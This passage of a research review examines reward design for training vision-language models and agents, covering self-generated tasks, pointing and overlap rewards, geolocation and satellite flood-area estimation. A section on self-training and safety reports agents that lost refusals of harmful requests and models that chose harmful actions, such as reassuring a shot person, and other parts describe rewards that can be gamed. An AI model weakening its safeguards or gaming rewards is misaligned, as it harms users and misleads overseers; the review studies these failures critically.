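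Some of the gain may come from formatting answers correctly. On tests such as SQuAD, where the answer appears in a passage supplied with the question, the evaluation scored only the text inside the answer tags, and the solver's reward directly trained the model to use those tags. Accuracy on SQuAD rose from 78.2 to 92.3 per cent, which accounts for about a fifth of the average gain in the run that began with 16 questions. The score on a mathematics test also rose, from 60.4 to 68.2 per cent, so the benefit appeared to extend beyond reading passages.

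In *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), an agent explores a software environment before it has a task. A language model then turns the record of that exploration into a task and extracts a reference solution from the agent's actions. An agent replays the solution to check that it is feasible. The method can set tasks that the agent could not yet solve unaided, because the record already contains the solution.

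The environment determines whether each action works, but a language model writes the task and estimates how much each step of a later attempt contributed to the result. Suppose the agent enters a school on a map and the language model mistakenly writes the task as "go to the hospital". Replaying the actions would confirm that they work, but not that they lead to a hospital.

### Better perception or better answers

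The papers on all three image methods report gains for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives percentage accuracy on three tests of mathematics with images, before and after training. The Vision-Zero scores are for the version trained on computer-generated scenes.

| Test | EvoLMM | Vision-Zero | Agent0-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.5 → 70.5 | 68.2 → 72.2 | 67.8 → 75.6 |
| MathVision | 23.9 → 24.8 | 25.4 → 28.4 | 25.1 → 37.3 |
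| MathVerse | 43.8 → 44.9 | 49.0 → 53.2 | 46.3 → 53.1 |

EvoLMM also raised accuracy on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, from 84.0 to 86.7 per cent, and made smaller gains on four other tests. These are useful gains for training without labels. Vision-Zero needed only 2,000 generated scenes and 127 hours of computing on Nvidia processors. The methods with more external information gained more, but they differ in too many other ways to attribute this to their rewards. Agent0-VL, for example, had 200,000 worked examples.

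Differences in how papers evaluate a model can be larger than the gains from training. The same starting model scored 43.8 per cent on MathVerse in one paper and 49.0 in another, a gap more than four times EvoLMM's gain on that test. Thawakar and colleagues reported scores for a Vision-Zero model that beat their starting model by at most about 0.3 points on any of eight tests and scored slightly below it on MathVista, at 68.4 per cent. They used different evaluation software and may have tested an earlier version of the game, since they describe one that uses edited pairs of images. Their result still makes the larger gains reported for Vision-Zero less certain.

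Liu and colleagues drew training problems for Agent0-VL from MathVista, MathVerse, WeMath and ChartQA, then tested the model on the same four collections. They do not state whether they kept the training and test questions separate.

Thawakar and colleagues applied EvoLMM to three models from different developers, InternVL3-8B, Gemma3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. All three gained exactly 2.00 points on MathVista, 1.08 on MathVision, 1.30 on MathVerse and 0.99 on MMMU, a test of university subjects. Gains from separate runs on such different models would normally vary more. The match is unexplained, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

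Even if the gains hold, they do not show that the models interpret images better. EvoLMM's reward also trains the solver to answer briefly, which may make answers easier to extract. After training, the model gained 2.0 points on IFEval, a test of following written instructions, but only 0.8 on RefCOCOg, a test of finding a described object in an image. Points on different tests are not directly comparable, but the IFEval gain suggests that some of the improvement had little to do with images.

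In a partial comparison, a run with a majority-vote reward used the same starting model but improved only three of eight scores and lowered the other five. Training on self-written questions was therefore not enough by itself. Thawakar and colleagues do not make clear whether this run had the same length penalty, so the difference might come partly from answer format. In mathematics, by contrast, Tan and colleagues found that rewarding the share of matching answers did worse than a majority vote. A run that rewarded only short, properly formatted answers would help show how much format matters. Repeating the tests without the images would show how much of the gain depended on seeing them.

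Vision-Zero offers somewhat better evidence of improved perception. The version trained on generated scenes raised its score from 76.8 to 79.5 per cent on MMVP, which tests visual differences that models often miss. The game does not train the model on these questions, but the model may also have learned to reason more carefully about what it already saw.

It is also unclear how long EvoLMM can train safely. The main paper reports 6,000 steps with one question each, about one question per image. In mathematics, the most stable majority-vote run went through nearly 70,000 problems before it collapsed. But EvoLMM's supplement gives a batch size of 128 instead of 1, which would mean far more questions. Thawakar and colleagues report one form of collapse when the solver made 12 attempts per question instead of five. Its answers became almost identical, and the proposer moved towards excessively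 hard questions. In mathematics, too, more attempts per vote brought collapse sooner.

### Self-training and safety

Munir and colleagues cite *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) to support the claim that coherent internal rewards can reinforce wrong behaviour. The cited paper studies agents that change through experience and mainly measures whether they remain safe.

Shao and colleagues tested published models before and after self-training. Models trained with Absolute Zero became less safe on tests of harmful requests, and the coding models refused fewer requests for risky code. In a separate 200-step run, safety declined gradually. SEAgent, an agent trained to use a computer, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

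Other experiments changed an agent's memory without training the model. After a coding agent summarised its experience over three rounds, its refusal rate on harmful programming requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the success rate of those requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

The researchers also gave leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, records of past actions and the feedback those actions had received. The 40 test cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the models chose actions that had worked well before but harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, a model reassured someone who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

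These results give only limited support to the claim about internal rewards. Absolute Zero's models became less safe even though an external check marked their answers. Training can probably damage a property the reward doesn't measure, even if the reward measures another property accurately. The memory experiments come closer to reinforcing wrong behaviour, but the misleading signal there was past feedback that the researchers had written into the records, rather than the model's agreement with itself.

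The comparisons before and after training also leave the cause of the lower refusal rate uncertain, because ordinary fine-tuning on human-written tasks can weaken refusals too. A lower refusal rate does not show that an agent has become worse at counting boats or reading charts. A more direct test would train copies of one agent on the same tasks, some with internal rewards and some with external checks, and measure both accuracy and safety throughout training.

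## Locating objects: matching an answer compared with measuring the error

A count of the boats in a harbour is either right or wrong, but a model locating one boat can miss by a few pixels or by half the photograph. Several research groups therefore base the model's reward on the size of its error. This reward is an external check, but its usefulness depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it.

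### What a right-or-wrong score leaves out

Suppose a robot has to find a free spot on a table in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high. The free spot is a square 60 pixels across. If any point inside the square scores 1 and any other point scores 0, a point 5 pixels outside scores the same as one 400 pixels outside. A random point lands in the square only 0.36 per cent of the time, so about 3 in 100 groups of eight random points would include a hit. In the other 97, all eight rewards are equal and GRPO provides no training signal, even if one point only just missed.

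Multiple-choice questions have the opposite problem, because guesses succeed too often. A random guess on a four-way question earns 0.25 on average, and in nine out of ten groups of eight guesses, at least one is right. Training then reinforces the lucky guess and the reasoning that preceded it. Unbalanced answers make guessing even easier. Chen, Uy and colleagues (2025) report in *SpaceTools* that more than 75 per cent of the yes-or-no answers in RoboSpatial, a collection of spatial questions for robots, were "no". A model that always answered "no" would earn more than 0.75 on average without looking at the image, so the researchers balanced the answers before training.

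### Overlap and distance

For regions, the usual graded reward is their overlap, measured by intersection over union. When two equal squares of side s are offset sideways by d, and d is no larger than s, it equals

(s − d) / (s + d)

Two 100-pixel boxes offset by 10 pixels have an overlap score of 0.82, but two 20-pixel boxes with the same offset score only one third, so a given error lowers the score more for a small object. Boxes that don't overlap score zero however far apart they are. A model that is still far from the target therefore learns no more from overlap than from a right-or-wrong score. A reward based on distance can still favour the nearer box.

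When an image contains several objects, the reward needs a rule for missing boxes. The formula in *SpaceTools* takes each predicted box's best overlap with any true box and averages over the predicted boxes, so a model that draws one perfect box in a picture of six boats scores 1 despite missing five. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a technical report from Tencent on a model for robots and other physical agents, avoids this problem. Its reward pairs predicted boxes with true ones, then multiplies their average overlap by the smaller of the two box counts divided by the larger. The same single box would score one sixth.

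### Pointing rewards in *SpaceTools*

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, to answer spatial questions with tools that point at objects, outline them, estimate depth and plan grasps. Their reward for pointing starts from the distance d between the predicted point and the centre of the target region, in coordinates that run from 0 to 1:

distance reward = (e^(−5d) − e^(−5√2)) / (1 − e^(−5√2))

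The longest possible distance is √2, from one corner of the image to the opposite corner, so the reward falls from 1 at the centre of the target region to 0 at that distance. A further rule raises the reward to 1 for any point inside the target region.

Chen and colleagues compared this reward with three others by training on 1,000 questions about free space. The first was the right-or-wrong score. The second gave a miss half of e^(−s), where s is the distance from the predicted point to the edge of the region. The third measured how much the region's area would grow if its outline stretched to include the predicted point. The table shows the value of each formula for points straight out from the middle of one side of the 60-pixel square, and the accuracy they measured after training.

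| Reward based on | Inside | 5 pixels outside | 100 pixels outside | 400 pixels outside | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.57 |
| Distance to the edge | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 21.31 |
| Added area | 1 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 22.95 |
| Distance to the centre | 1 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 35.25 |

Training with the reward based on distance to the centre gave more than twice the accuracy of training with the right-or-wrong reward. The percentages fit a test of 122 questions, which would mean 43 correct answers against 19. Chance in the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it could explain the other two graded rewards' gains of seven and nine questions over the right-or-wrong reward.

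Without the rule that every hit earns 1, the centre-distance reward reached only 14.8 per cent, slightly less than the right-or-wrong score. One likely reason is that distance to the centre can favour a miss over a hit. For example, if the target is a shelf 800 pixels long and 40 high, a point 30 pixels above its centre misses but earns 0.86, while a point on the shelf 380 pixels from the centre earns 0.15. Removing the rule hardly changed the accuracy of the other two graded rewards, which supports this explanation because they already give every hit full or nearly full marks.

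The prompt mattered almost as much as the reward. When Chen and colleagues removed two worked examples of tool use from the prompt, accuracy with their best reward fell to 17.21 per cent. An extra reward for correct format did not help.

The rule for hits gives the model no reason to aim for the middle of a region. In one robot trial, the model chose a point just inside the edge of a free area, and the robot put a flashlight down on the rim of a box. Shrinking the target region by half the object's width before scoring would have made that point a miss.

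The fully trained model answered 52.5 per cent of the free-space questions correctly. Without tools, training on the same questions reached 28.7 per cent with reinforcement learning and 41.8 per cent with imitation of the correct answers. The average on three spatial tests fell only from 52.5 to 51.0 when the final stage of reinforcement learning was left out, but fell to 41.7 without the demonstrations from a teacher that had learned to point by reinforcement learning. Much of the improvement therefore came from the tools and from demonstrations of how to use them.

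### A different reward for each kind of output

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* assigns each training question a reward that suits its answer. The table gives the main rules. If a formula gives a negative number, the reward is zero.

| Output | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Intersection over union | 50-pixel offset between 100-pixel boxes: 0.33 |
| One point | 1 − distance / 200, in coordinates from 0 to 1,000 | 100 units away: 0.5 |
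| Path | 1 − 2 × Fréchet distance, adjusted for length | Distance of 0.1: 0.8 |
| Size or distance | 1 − 2 × relative error | 30 m answered as 36 m: 0.6 |
| Order of steps | Longest run of steps in the right order, with gaps allowed, as a share of all steps | A, B, C, D answered as A, C, B, D: 0.75 |
| Count, choice, or yes or no | 1 for an exact match | Six boats answered as five: 0 |
| Open-ended answer | A judge's verdict of 1 or 0 | – |

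The judge, a language model, compares open-ended answers with a reference. It also extracts the final letter, number or direction from a response when a program cannot, so that a correct answer does not lose its reward because of its layout. If the judge fails to return a verdict, the trainer leaves that response out of the update instead of counting it as wrong. For positions and distances, the judge may extract the answer, but a formula scores it.

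Under each formula, some errors also bring no extra penalty. The reward for a point is zero at 200 units and beyond, so it cannot guide a model that is further away. The reward for distances uses relative error, so an answer of 36 metres for a true 30 earns 0.6, while 30 centimetres for a true 20 earns nothing. That may suit a description of a harbour, but a robot arm can tolerate a 10-centimetre error more easily than a 6-metre one. To score an object's pose, *SpaceTools* has the model predict where the eight corners of a box around the object appear in the image, then compares the outline of those corners with the true outline. Swapping the front and back corners leaves the outline unchanged, so an otherwise correct prediction still earns 1 even though the object faces the wrong way.

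The Tencent researchers ran into two problems when they mixed these rewards in one training run. One was scale. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which hides how small the differences between rewards are. The researchers divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, so small differences in reward lead to small updates.

The other problem was that the two types of reward favoured different behaviour. According to the report, graded rewards for positions led to short, decisive answers, while right-or-wrong rewards for choices and plans worked better with long, exploratory reasoning. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each type and merged the two copies' weights.

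The merged model averaged 65.6 per cent over 38 tests, compared with 61.2 per cent for the best model of similar size. On Where2Place, which tests whether a model can find a free spot to put something down, it scored 65.0 and came last of the five models compared. The researchers also changed the training data and the model's design, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the rewards.

### Where the true positions come from

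A reward that measures error needs the true value, which can be expensive to obtain. For some training examples about depth, the Tencent researchers used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and projected the measurements onto photographs from the same vehicle. In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, the training images are generated web pages, so the page's code gives the position of every button. These labels cost little, but they don't cover physical scenes such as streets or kitchens.

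In *World2VLM*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated their labels together with the images. They started from a photograph and chose a camera movement, such as a step forward and a turn to the right. They then used a world model, which predicts how a scene will look after an action, to generate the resulting view. They asked a vision-language model how far the camera had moved, how far it had turned, or where an object would appear afterwards. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for format, correctness, numerical accuracy of distances and angles, geometry, and the order of movements. Terms that do not apply to a question are set to zero.

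Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 36.6 per cent on four spatial tests before this training. Imitating correct answers raised the average to 46.8, and reinforcement learning with the combined reward raised it to 52.1. On SAT-Real, a test with real photographs, the three scores were 44.7, 64.0 and 72.7. The gain from reinforcement learning does not show how much the numerical term contributed, because the reward also depended on correct answers and valid format.

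The labels in *World2VLM* record the movement that the researchers requested. If the world model turns the scene by 25 degrees when they ask for 30, an answer of 30 earns the full reward and the more accurate answer of 25 earns less. A separate detector model supplied the positions of objects. The vision-language model being trained did not produce these labels, so it cannot raise its reward by agreeing with itself, but the reward is only as accurate as the world model and the detector. The improvement on real photographs suggests that their errors were small enough for training to be useful.

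### Photographs taken at an unknown place

In geolocation, the task of working out where a photograph was taken, a reward for matching place names can differ from one based on distance. Suppose a photograph was taken in Strasbourg, on the French side of the Rhine. An answer of Kehl, in Germany, is off by about 5 kilometres, and an answer of Nice, in France, is off by about 540. A reward for the correct city gives both answers 0, while a reward for the correct country gives Nice 1 and Kehl 0.

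GeoAgent trains models to predict a location on Earth and bases the reward on the distance between the predicted and true locations. Any such reward needs a scale that sets how quickly it falls with distance. If it halves every 500 kilometres, an answer 5 kilometres away gets 0.99 of the full reward, which leaves little reason to find the right street. If it halves every 5 kilometres, answers on the wrong side of the country and on the wrong continent both get almost nothing. The distance should be measured along the Earth's surface rather than in degrees, because a degree of longitude is about 111 kilometres at the equator but only half that at 60 degrees north.

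Geo-R1 rewards a model for matching a street-level photograph with the satellite view of the same place. The trainer only needs to know which images belong together, and the model does not have to state coordinates. A correct match is stronger evidence of spatial understanding when the alternatives look similar. Matching a photograph of a city street is much easier when the other satellite views show deserts than when they show neighbouring streets with similar roofs.

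### Finding the step that failed

The size of an error does not show its cause. Suppose the question is how far the red boat is from the jetty, and the true distance is 30 metres. One rollout measures from the wrong boat and answers 60. Another picks the right boat but measures to the wrong end of the jetty and answers 36. A third measures the right things but subtracts incorrectly and answers 27. A right-or-wrong reward gives all three zero. The relative-error formula gives them 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so training favours the third, but it reinforces that rollout's faulty subtraction along with its correct measurements.

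In *Policy-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Spatial Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, Yang and Chen (2026) tried to score the steps separately. They divided spatial reasoning into perception (what is in the image), decomposition (which smaller questions to answer) and inference (how the answer follows). Their method, CALIPER, has a judge compare each part of a response with a written reference, and adds the three scores to the reward for a correct answer. During training, CALIPER adjusts the weights of the scores by estimating, within each group that contains both right and wrong answers, how strongly each score is associated with a correct answer. Scores with a stronger association get more weight. The reward can differ between rollouts even when all the answers are wrong, so the model can still learn from them.

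The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points, when Yang and Chen replaced a reward for the final answer with CALIPER. DAPO and GSPO are variants of GRPO that use the reward differently when updating the model.

| Training method | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +3.0 | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| DAPO | 0.0 | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| GSPO | +1.7 | −0.8 | +0.6 |

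All three models improved with GRPO. With the other methods, the final-answer reward did better on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and most of the remaining gains were small. Each average covers eight tests of 200 questions, so differences under a point may be due to chance. Scoring how well a response matches each part of a reference therefore helps in some set-ups but is not reliably better than checking the final answer.

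The quality of the step scores may be part of the reason. A vision-language model drafted the references for about 1,000 training questions, and a text-only model revised them. The judge measures how much of a reference the response covers. This is a text-level reward, so a response can repeat the reference's description of the boats without having located them. In the runs on Qwen3-VL-4B, reference coverage rose while answer accuracy went up and down.

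Tools can also cause errors. Chen and colleagues examined 30 failed grasp predictions and attributed 23 to a tool and 7 to the model's reasoning. In a robot trial, every model they tested failed to pick up a soft toy because the pointing tool could not distinguish it from a rigid one. A reward based on the final position would penalize the model for all of these failures, including those where it had sent the right query to the right tool.

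### Rewarding where a model looks

*Learning to Look Beyond Screens* measures an intermediate step directly. Its model can use a tool to crop and enlarge up to three parts of a screenshot before it points to the target. A reward for the final point gives the same score whether or not the crops helped. The researchers therefore added a reward for the crop that best overlaps the target, with deductions for repeated crops, crops that drift away from the target and each use of the tool. The model receives this reward only if its final point is right.

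Overlap is a poor measure of a crop's usefulness when the target is small. A 20-pixel icon inside a 200-pixel crop gives an intersection over union of only 0.01, even though the crop may show exactly what the model needs. For targets that cover less than 5 per cent of the screen, the researchers added a bonus for crops that contain the target's centre. They describe overlap as a proxy for relevance that does not directly evaluate how the model interprets the crop. For example, a model can enlarge the correct part of the screen and still misread the label there.

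The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as each part of the reward was added. The general test uses images that are not screenshots.

| Training | Finding targets on screens | General perception |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 78.56 | 42.10 |
| Reward for final point and format | 79.19 | 40.87 |
| Adding crop overlap | 79.25 | 41.63 |
| Adding the small-target bonus | 79.70 | 43.26 |
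| Adding the text critic | 80.39 | 45.07 |

Rewarding only the final point made the model slightly better at finding targets on screens and slightly worse at general perception. Also rewarding crop overlap recovered part of that loss, and adding the bonus turned it into a gain. The text critic, which does not receive the image, raised general perception by another 1.8 points. A text-level reward can therefore be useful alongside a measured one, at least when it counts only for successful attempts.

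The gains were uneven on spatial questions. Compared with imitation alone, the full reward raised this model's counting score from 42.5 to 48.8 per cent, but its score on locating things fell from 51.3 to 50.0 and its depth score stayed at 37.6. For the other model in the study, Qwen3.8-27B, locating improved by 2.1 points and depth fell by 0.6, while the overall score rose by 7.1. Training on exact screen positions helped both models inspect images more effectively but did little for their judgement of depth.

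## Satellite image analysis: a plausible flood area from invalid steps

Rewards based on measured error are hard to use for floods because the true flooded area is rarely known. Nobody measures the whole edge of the water as the satellite passes over. An agent estimates the area through a series of tool calls, and one wrong setting can make the result several times too large or too small without causing an error message. Munir and colleagues use this task to show how an agent can reach a believable answer through invalid steps. Simple arithmetic for a flood of 12 square kilometres at 60 degrees north shows how large the errors can be.

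### From pixels to square kilometres

The agent starts with one image from before the flood and one from after it. Each pixel covers a square of ground 10 metres across, or 100 square metres. A tool marks the water in both images. It finds 200,000 water pixels in the later image, and 80,000 of those were already water in the earlier one. The other 120,000 pixels are newly flooded, so the flooded area is 120,000 × 100 square metres, or 12 square kilometres.

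To compare the flood with a land-use map with 20-metre pixels, the agent resamples the flood map, recomputing its values on the coarser grid. Each new pixel covers 400 square metres, so the flood now takes up 30,000 pixels. If the agent still multiplies the pixel count by 100, it gets 3 square kilometres.

Resampling can also destroy detail. A flooded ditch 10 metres wide that lines up with the grid fills half of each 20-metre pixel it crosses. The ditch disappears if the tool marks a pixel as flooded only when more than half of it is under water, and doubles in area if the tool marks every pixel that contains any water. The agent cannot recover the true width from the coarser map.

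The map projection can also distort the measured area. A coordinate reference system defines how a file's coordinates correspond to places on the Earth. Web Mercator, which most online maps use, stretches distances by a factor of 1/cos(latitude) in each direction, so it multiplies areas by 1/cos²(latitude). The table gives the area an agent would measure in Web Mercator for a flood of 12 square kilometres.

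| Latitude | Measured area (km²) |
|---|---|
| 0° | 12 |
| 30° | 16 |
| 45° | 24 |
| 60° | 48 |

Web Mercator coordinates are in metres, so the units give no warning. Converting the map to an equal-area projection before measuring avoids the error.

The images must also come from a suitable time window. If the earlier image is from the dry season, when rivers and lakes covered 5 square kilometres instead of 8, the agent counts 3 square kilometres of ordinary seasonal water as flood and gets a flood area of 15 square kilometres.

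Even the order of two valid steps can change the result. A common water index is (green − near-infrared) / (green + near-infrared), where each term is the share of light the ground reflects in that band. Values above zero often count as water. Suppose half of a 20-metre pixel is water, with a green reflectance of 0.08 and a near-infrared reflectance of 0.02, and the other half is vegetation, with 0.08 and 0.30. Computing the index for each half gives 0.60 and −0.58, which average 0.01, so the pixel counts as water. Averaging the reflectances first gives 0.08 and 0.16 and an index of −0.33, so it counts as land. If the agent uses one order for the earlier image and the other for the later one, riverbanks will appear to change even if they haven't.

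### How rewards treat the errors

Suppose eight rollouts estimate the area. Five keep the old pixel size after resampling, one measures in Web Mercator, and one works correctly. The eighth makes both mistakes by resampling the map to 20-metre pixels in Web Mercator and then multiplying by the old pixel size. At 60 degrees latitude, each of those pixels covers 10 metres of ground in each direction, so the mistakes cancel out.

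| Rollouts | Answer (km²) | Completion reward | Majority vote | True area, within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the old pixel size | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One in Web Mercator | 48 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One with both mistakes | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One with valid steps | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The completion reward is the same for all eight. If every rollout finishes, this gives GRPO no learning signal. If some other rollouts crash, training reinforces every one that finishes, whether it answers 3, 12 or 48. A judge that reads only the written report could not separate them either, since all three are believable flood sizes.

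Under the majority vote, each rollout that answered 3 gets an advantage of +0.77, and the valid rollout gets −1.29. Rollouts can easily share this mistake because they use the same tools with the same default settings, just as rollouts that share an image encoding can all fail to detect the same boat.

Rewarding an agent for reporting the true area also rewards the two mistakes, but only at latitudes where they cancel out. The same steps would give 6 square kilometres at 45 degrees and 3 at the equator. The result is within 10 per cent of the true area only between about 58 and 62 degrees. Training on floods at many latitudes would therefore discourage this procedure even if nobody checked the steps, but the trainer would need to know the true areas of many floods.

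### Why the errors stay hidden

Munir and colleagues argue that agent training often relies on assumptions that don't hold for satellite work. An agent can repeat a web search without changing the web, but resampling and reprojection produce new data on which every later step depends. After a wrong choice, the file still opens, the next tool runs, and the result has the right unit. An agent that reviews its own reasoning may find that every step follows from the one before. To find the error, it has to check the work against something outside that reasoning, such as the file's metadata, the date of the flood or conditions on the ground.

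They call these difficulties structural and conclude that an agent that improves itself through internal agreement may settle on a stable but incorrect method. The flood example supports this reasoning, but other fields differ only in degree. A program that treats dollars as euros also runs without an error, and the unsorted median program passed its tests. If the agent keeps the original images, it can recover the detail lost in resampling by repeating the step, but somebody must first notice the mistake, which is harder.

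Some of these errors need not arise in training. Munir and colleagues advise developers to use fixed procedures for routine operations, such as reprojecting to a chosen coordinate system and computing an index, rather than let an agent decide how to do them. An area tool that always reads the pixel size from the file and converts to an equal-area projection would prevent both wrong area figures, the 3 and the 48. Munir and colleagues also consider agents premature for tasks where nobody can validate the intermediate results.

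### Checks and rewards for each step

For the remaining decisions, Munir and colleagues propose that the agent keep a structured record of its data. The record holds the coordinate reference system, pixel size, area covered, time window, type of sensor, uncertainty and history of processing. Before a tool runs, a feasibility check applies six yes-or-no tests to this record:

feasible = coordinates ∧ extent ∧ resolution ∧ dates ∧ sensor ∧ provenance

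The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single failure blocks the tool. Provenance is the record of where the data came from. Computing the water index without a near-infrared band would fail the sensor test. The paper says the coordinate test requires valid coordinate information, which a Web Mercator file has. Blocking the error at 60 degrees would require a stricter rule for tools that measure area.

A reward then grades each permitted step:

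step reward = λ₁ × geospatial quality + λ₂ × physical validity − λ₃ × cost − λ₄ × irreversibility

The λs are weights. Geospatial quality is a weighted average of five scores, each from 0 to 1, for coordinates, alignment, timing, units and provenance. Training would maximise the score for the final answer plus the sum of the step rewards, within a fixed budget for computing and tool calls.

Adding up the step rewards could encourage an agent to take unnecessary steps. Converting a map to the coordinate system it already uses changes nothing, but it could earn the full quality reward. If each such step earns 0.10 for quality and loses 0.02 as a penalty, ten of them add 0.8 to the total, while a correct answer might add 1. Averaging the rewards over steps would remove this incentive.

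For agents that train on their own signals, the paper proposes a constrained version:

maximise the average internal reward, subject to V ≥ δ at every step

V is a weighted average of five checks on each step, covering geometry, timing, physical validity, provenance and statistical reliability. δ is the minimum score. In the flood example, perfect checks would exclude the seven invalid rollouts before the vote and leave only the correct answer of 12.

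However, an average can hide a serious error. With equal weights, a step that fails the physical check because of a wrong unit but passes the other four perfectly has a V of 0.8. So does a step with a minor fault on all five. No threshold on V can separate the two steps, but requiring a minimum score on each check would. The paper presents all these formulas as conceptual design patterns and does not test any of them.

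### Correct answers and matching steps

Existing agents provide indirect evidence. *Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gave existing language models 104 tools for satellite data without training them further. Its test, Earth-Bench, has 248 questions and 13,729 images. Experts solved each question with a short program, and the researchers compared each agent's tool calls with the calls in that program. The table gives the scores as percentages.

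| Model | Final answer | Expert's tools, in any order | Exact sequence of tools | Tools and their settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 45.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.4 | 78.3 | 48.5 | 30.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 50.6 | 71.0 | 42.1 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 65.7 | 46.3 | 26.6 |

GPT-5 gave the most correct answers, but DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the experts' steps more closely. When the question spelled out the steps, GPT-5 matched the exact sequence slightly more often, but its answer accuracy fell to 62.4 per cent. Kimi K2 improved on both measures.

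Neither the step scores nor the final-answer score fully measures whether the steps were valid. A mismatched step may still be valid, because a problem may have several sound solutions, and the exact-sequence score penalises even a harmless extra step. Invalid steps can also lead to a correct answer, since some questions are multiple choice and the result of a wrong calculation can be closest to the correct option.

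In *OpenEarthAgent*, Shabbir, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), including Munir, trained Qwen3-4B to use such tools by imitating 14,538 worked examples, without reinforcement learning. They tested it on 1,169 others. In one test, the model received the correct earlier steps and chose the next one. In another, it ran the tools itself from start to finish, and GPT-4o-mini judged most of its answers against a reference. The table gives scores in per cent.

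| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool, given the earlier steps | 86.9 | 97.2 |
| Correct settings, given the earlier steps | 33.6 | 62.1 |
| Correct answer, given the earlier steps | 83.3 | 83.6 |
| Correct answer, running the tools itself | 13.7 | 45.3 |

Training mainly helped the model obtain correct results and hardly changed its ability to draw an answer from them. The last two rows still differ by 38 points because many answers fail when the agent has to produce the intermediate steps. The low score for settings, such as pixel size, date range and coordinate system, suggests one reason.

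Here too, following the reference steps more closely did not always lead to better answers. A version trained only on longer examples used the tools in the reference order in 64.9 per cent of tasks and answered 35.8 per cent correctly. A version trained only on shorter examples used the reference order in 61.4 per cent of tasks but answered 43.4 per cent correctly.

Before training, a program replayed every worked example to confirm that the tool calls ran and that coordinates and shapes were valid. This check can miss a wrong pixel size, because the calculation still runs. Shabbir and colleagues also inspected all the test examples by hand, partly to correct pixel sizes that gave unrealistic areas. They describe only targeted manual checks for the training examples, so similar errors may remain in that data.

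Completion is still a useful first goal, because a model has to reach an answer before it can give a correct one. Among the untrained models, Llama-3.1-8B left 94 per cent of the tasks unfinished and Mistral-7B left 98 per cent, so a reward for finishing could help at that stage.

*ThinkGeo* (Shabbir, Munir and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test that covers floods and other disasters, contains 436 tasks for 14 tools, using aerial and satellite images. The questions do not name the tools, so the agent has to plan the steps. The test scores both the steps and the final answer. Pixel sizes vary widely between the image collections. For example, 10,000 pixels cover 4 square metres in a flood photograph with 2-centimetre pixels, but about 12 hectares in a disaster image with 3.5-metre pixels.

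### Tools that run and return wrong results

*RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a tool runs normally but returns a false result. It examined 1,229 runs by existing agents on Earth-Bench, ThinkGeo and *TerraLogic* (Yan, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a test of multi-step reasoning about satellite images. It compared the tools' outputs about objects and places, such as counts and areas, with the reference steps and answers. Each percentage below, except the first, is a share of the tasks in the previous column.

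| Test | Tasks | Used a tool's finding (%) | Of these, had a wrong finding (%) | Of these, gave a matching wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-Bench | 248 | 88.7 | 22.7 | 82.0 |
| ThinkGeo | 436 | 91.7 | 41.3 | 91.5 |
| TerraLogic | 545 | 88.1 | 39.8 | 93.2 |

Multiplying these rates gives about 370 runs, or 30 per cent of the total, in which a wrong finding led to a matching wrong answer. These runs would still have received a reward for completing the tool calls without an error. The published accuracy of the three agents is 65.6, 9.8 and 25.7 per cent. If they were about as accurate in the full set of runs, wrong findings account for somewhat less than half of all wrong answers.

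This is good evidence that errors reach the final answer unnoticed. It is weaker evidence about projections and pixel sizes, because the examples that Liu and colleagues show are mostly tools misreading images, and their rates do not separate these errors from faulty settings. None of the four studies compares agents trained on different rewards, so the effect of a completion reward on a satellite agent remains an inference from these errors and from experiments in other fields.

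Liu and colleagues then built RSure-Agent, which checks each finding before the agent can use it. Each tool must return evidence of how it got its result, such as thresholds, outlines and pixel counts. A program first checks that the tool finished, that the required fields are present, that the coordinates and statistics are valid, and that the call does not repeat an earlier one. A second copy of the agent's model then looks at the image and the evidence, and either accepts the finding, rejects it or asks for more evidence.

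In one task, the agent had to measure the area covered by small vehicles. The tool returned 506.6 square metres, which passed every rule. The second copy detected that the outline also covered a swimming pool. After the tool corrected the outline, the area was 34.2 square metres, within the accepted range.

The second copy also receives a score for how well the tool has worked on similar tasks. To calculate it, Liu and colleagues ran the agent on 1,200 separate tasks and used

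score = (valid calls in correctly answered tasks + 1) / (all calls + 2)

Detecting objects for a count scored 0.93, but detecting change between two images, which a flood estimate depends on, scored only 0.32. Every tool call in a task is scored on the final answer, so an accurate map of the water counts against the tool if the agent later uses the wrong pixel size.

The table shows the effect of all these checks, in percentages, when the agent uses GPT-5. The last two columns cover only tasks with a wrong finding and give the share in which that finding led to a matching wrong answer.

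| Test | Correct answers, no checks | Correct answers, with checks | Errors carried through, no checks | Errors carried through, with checks |
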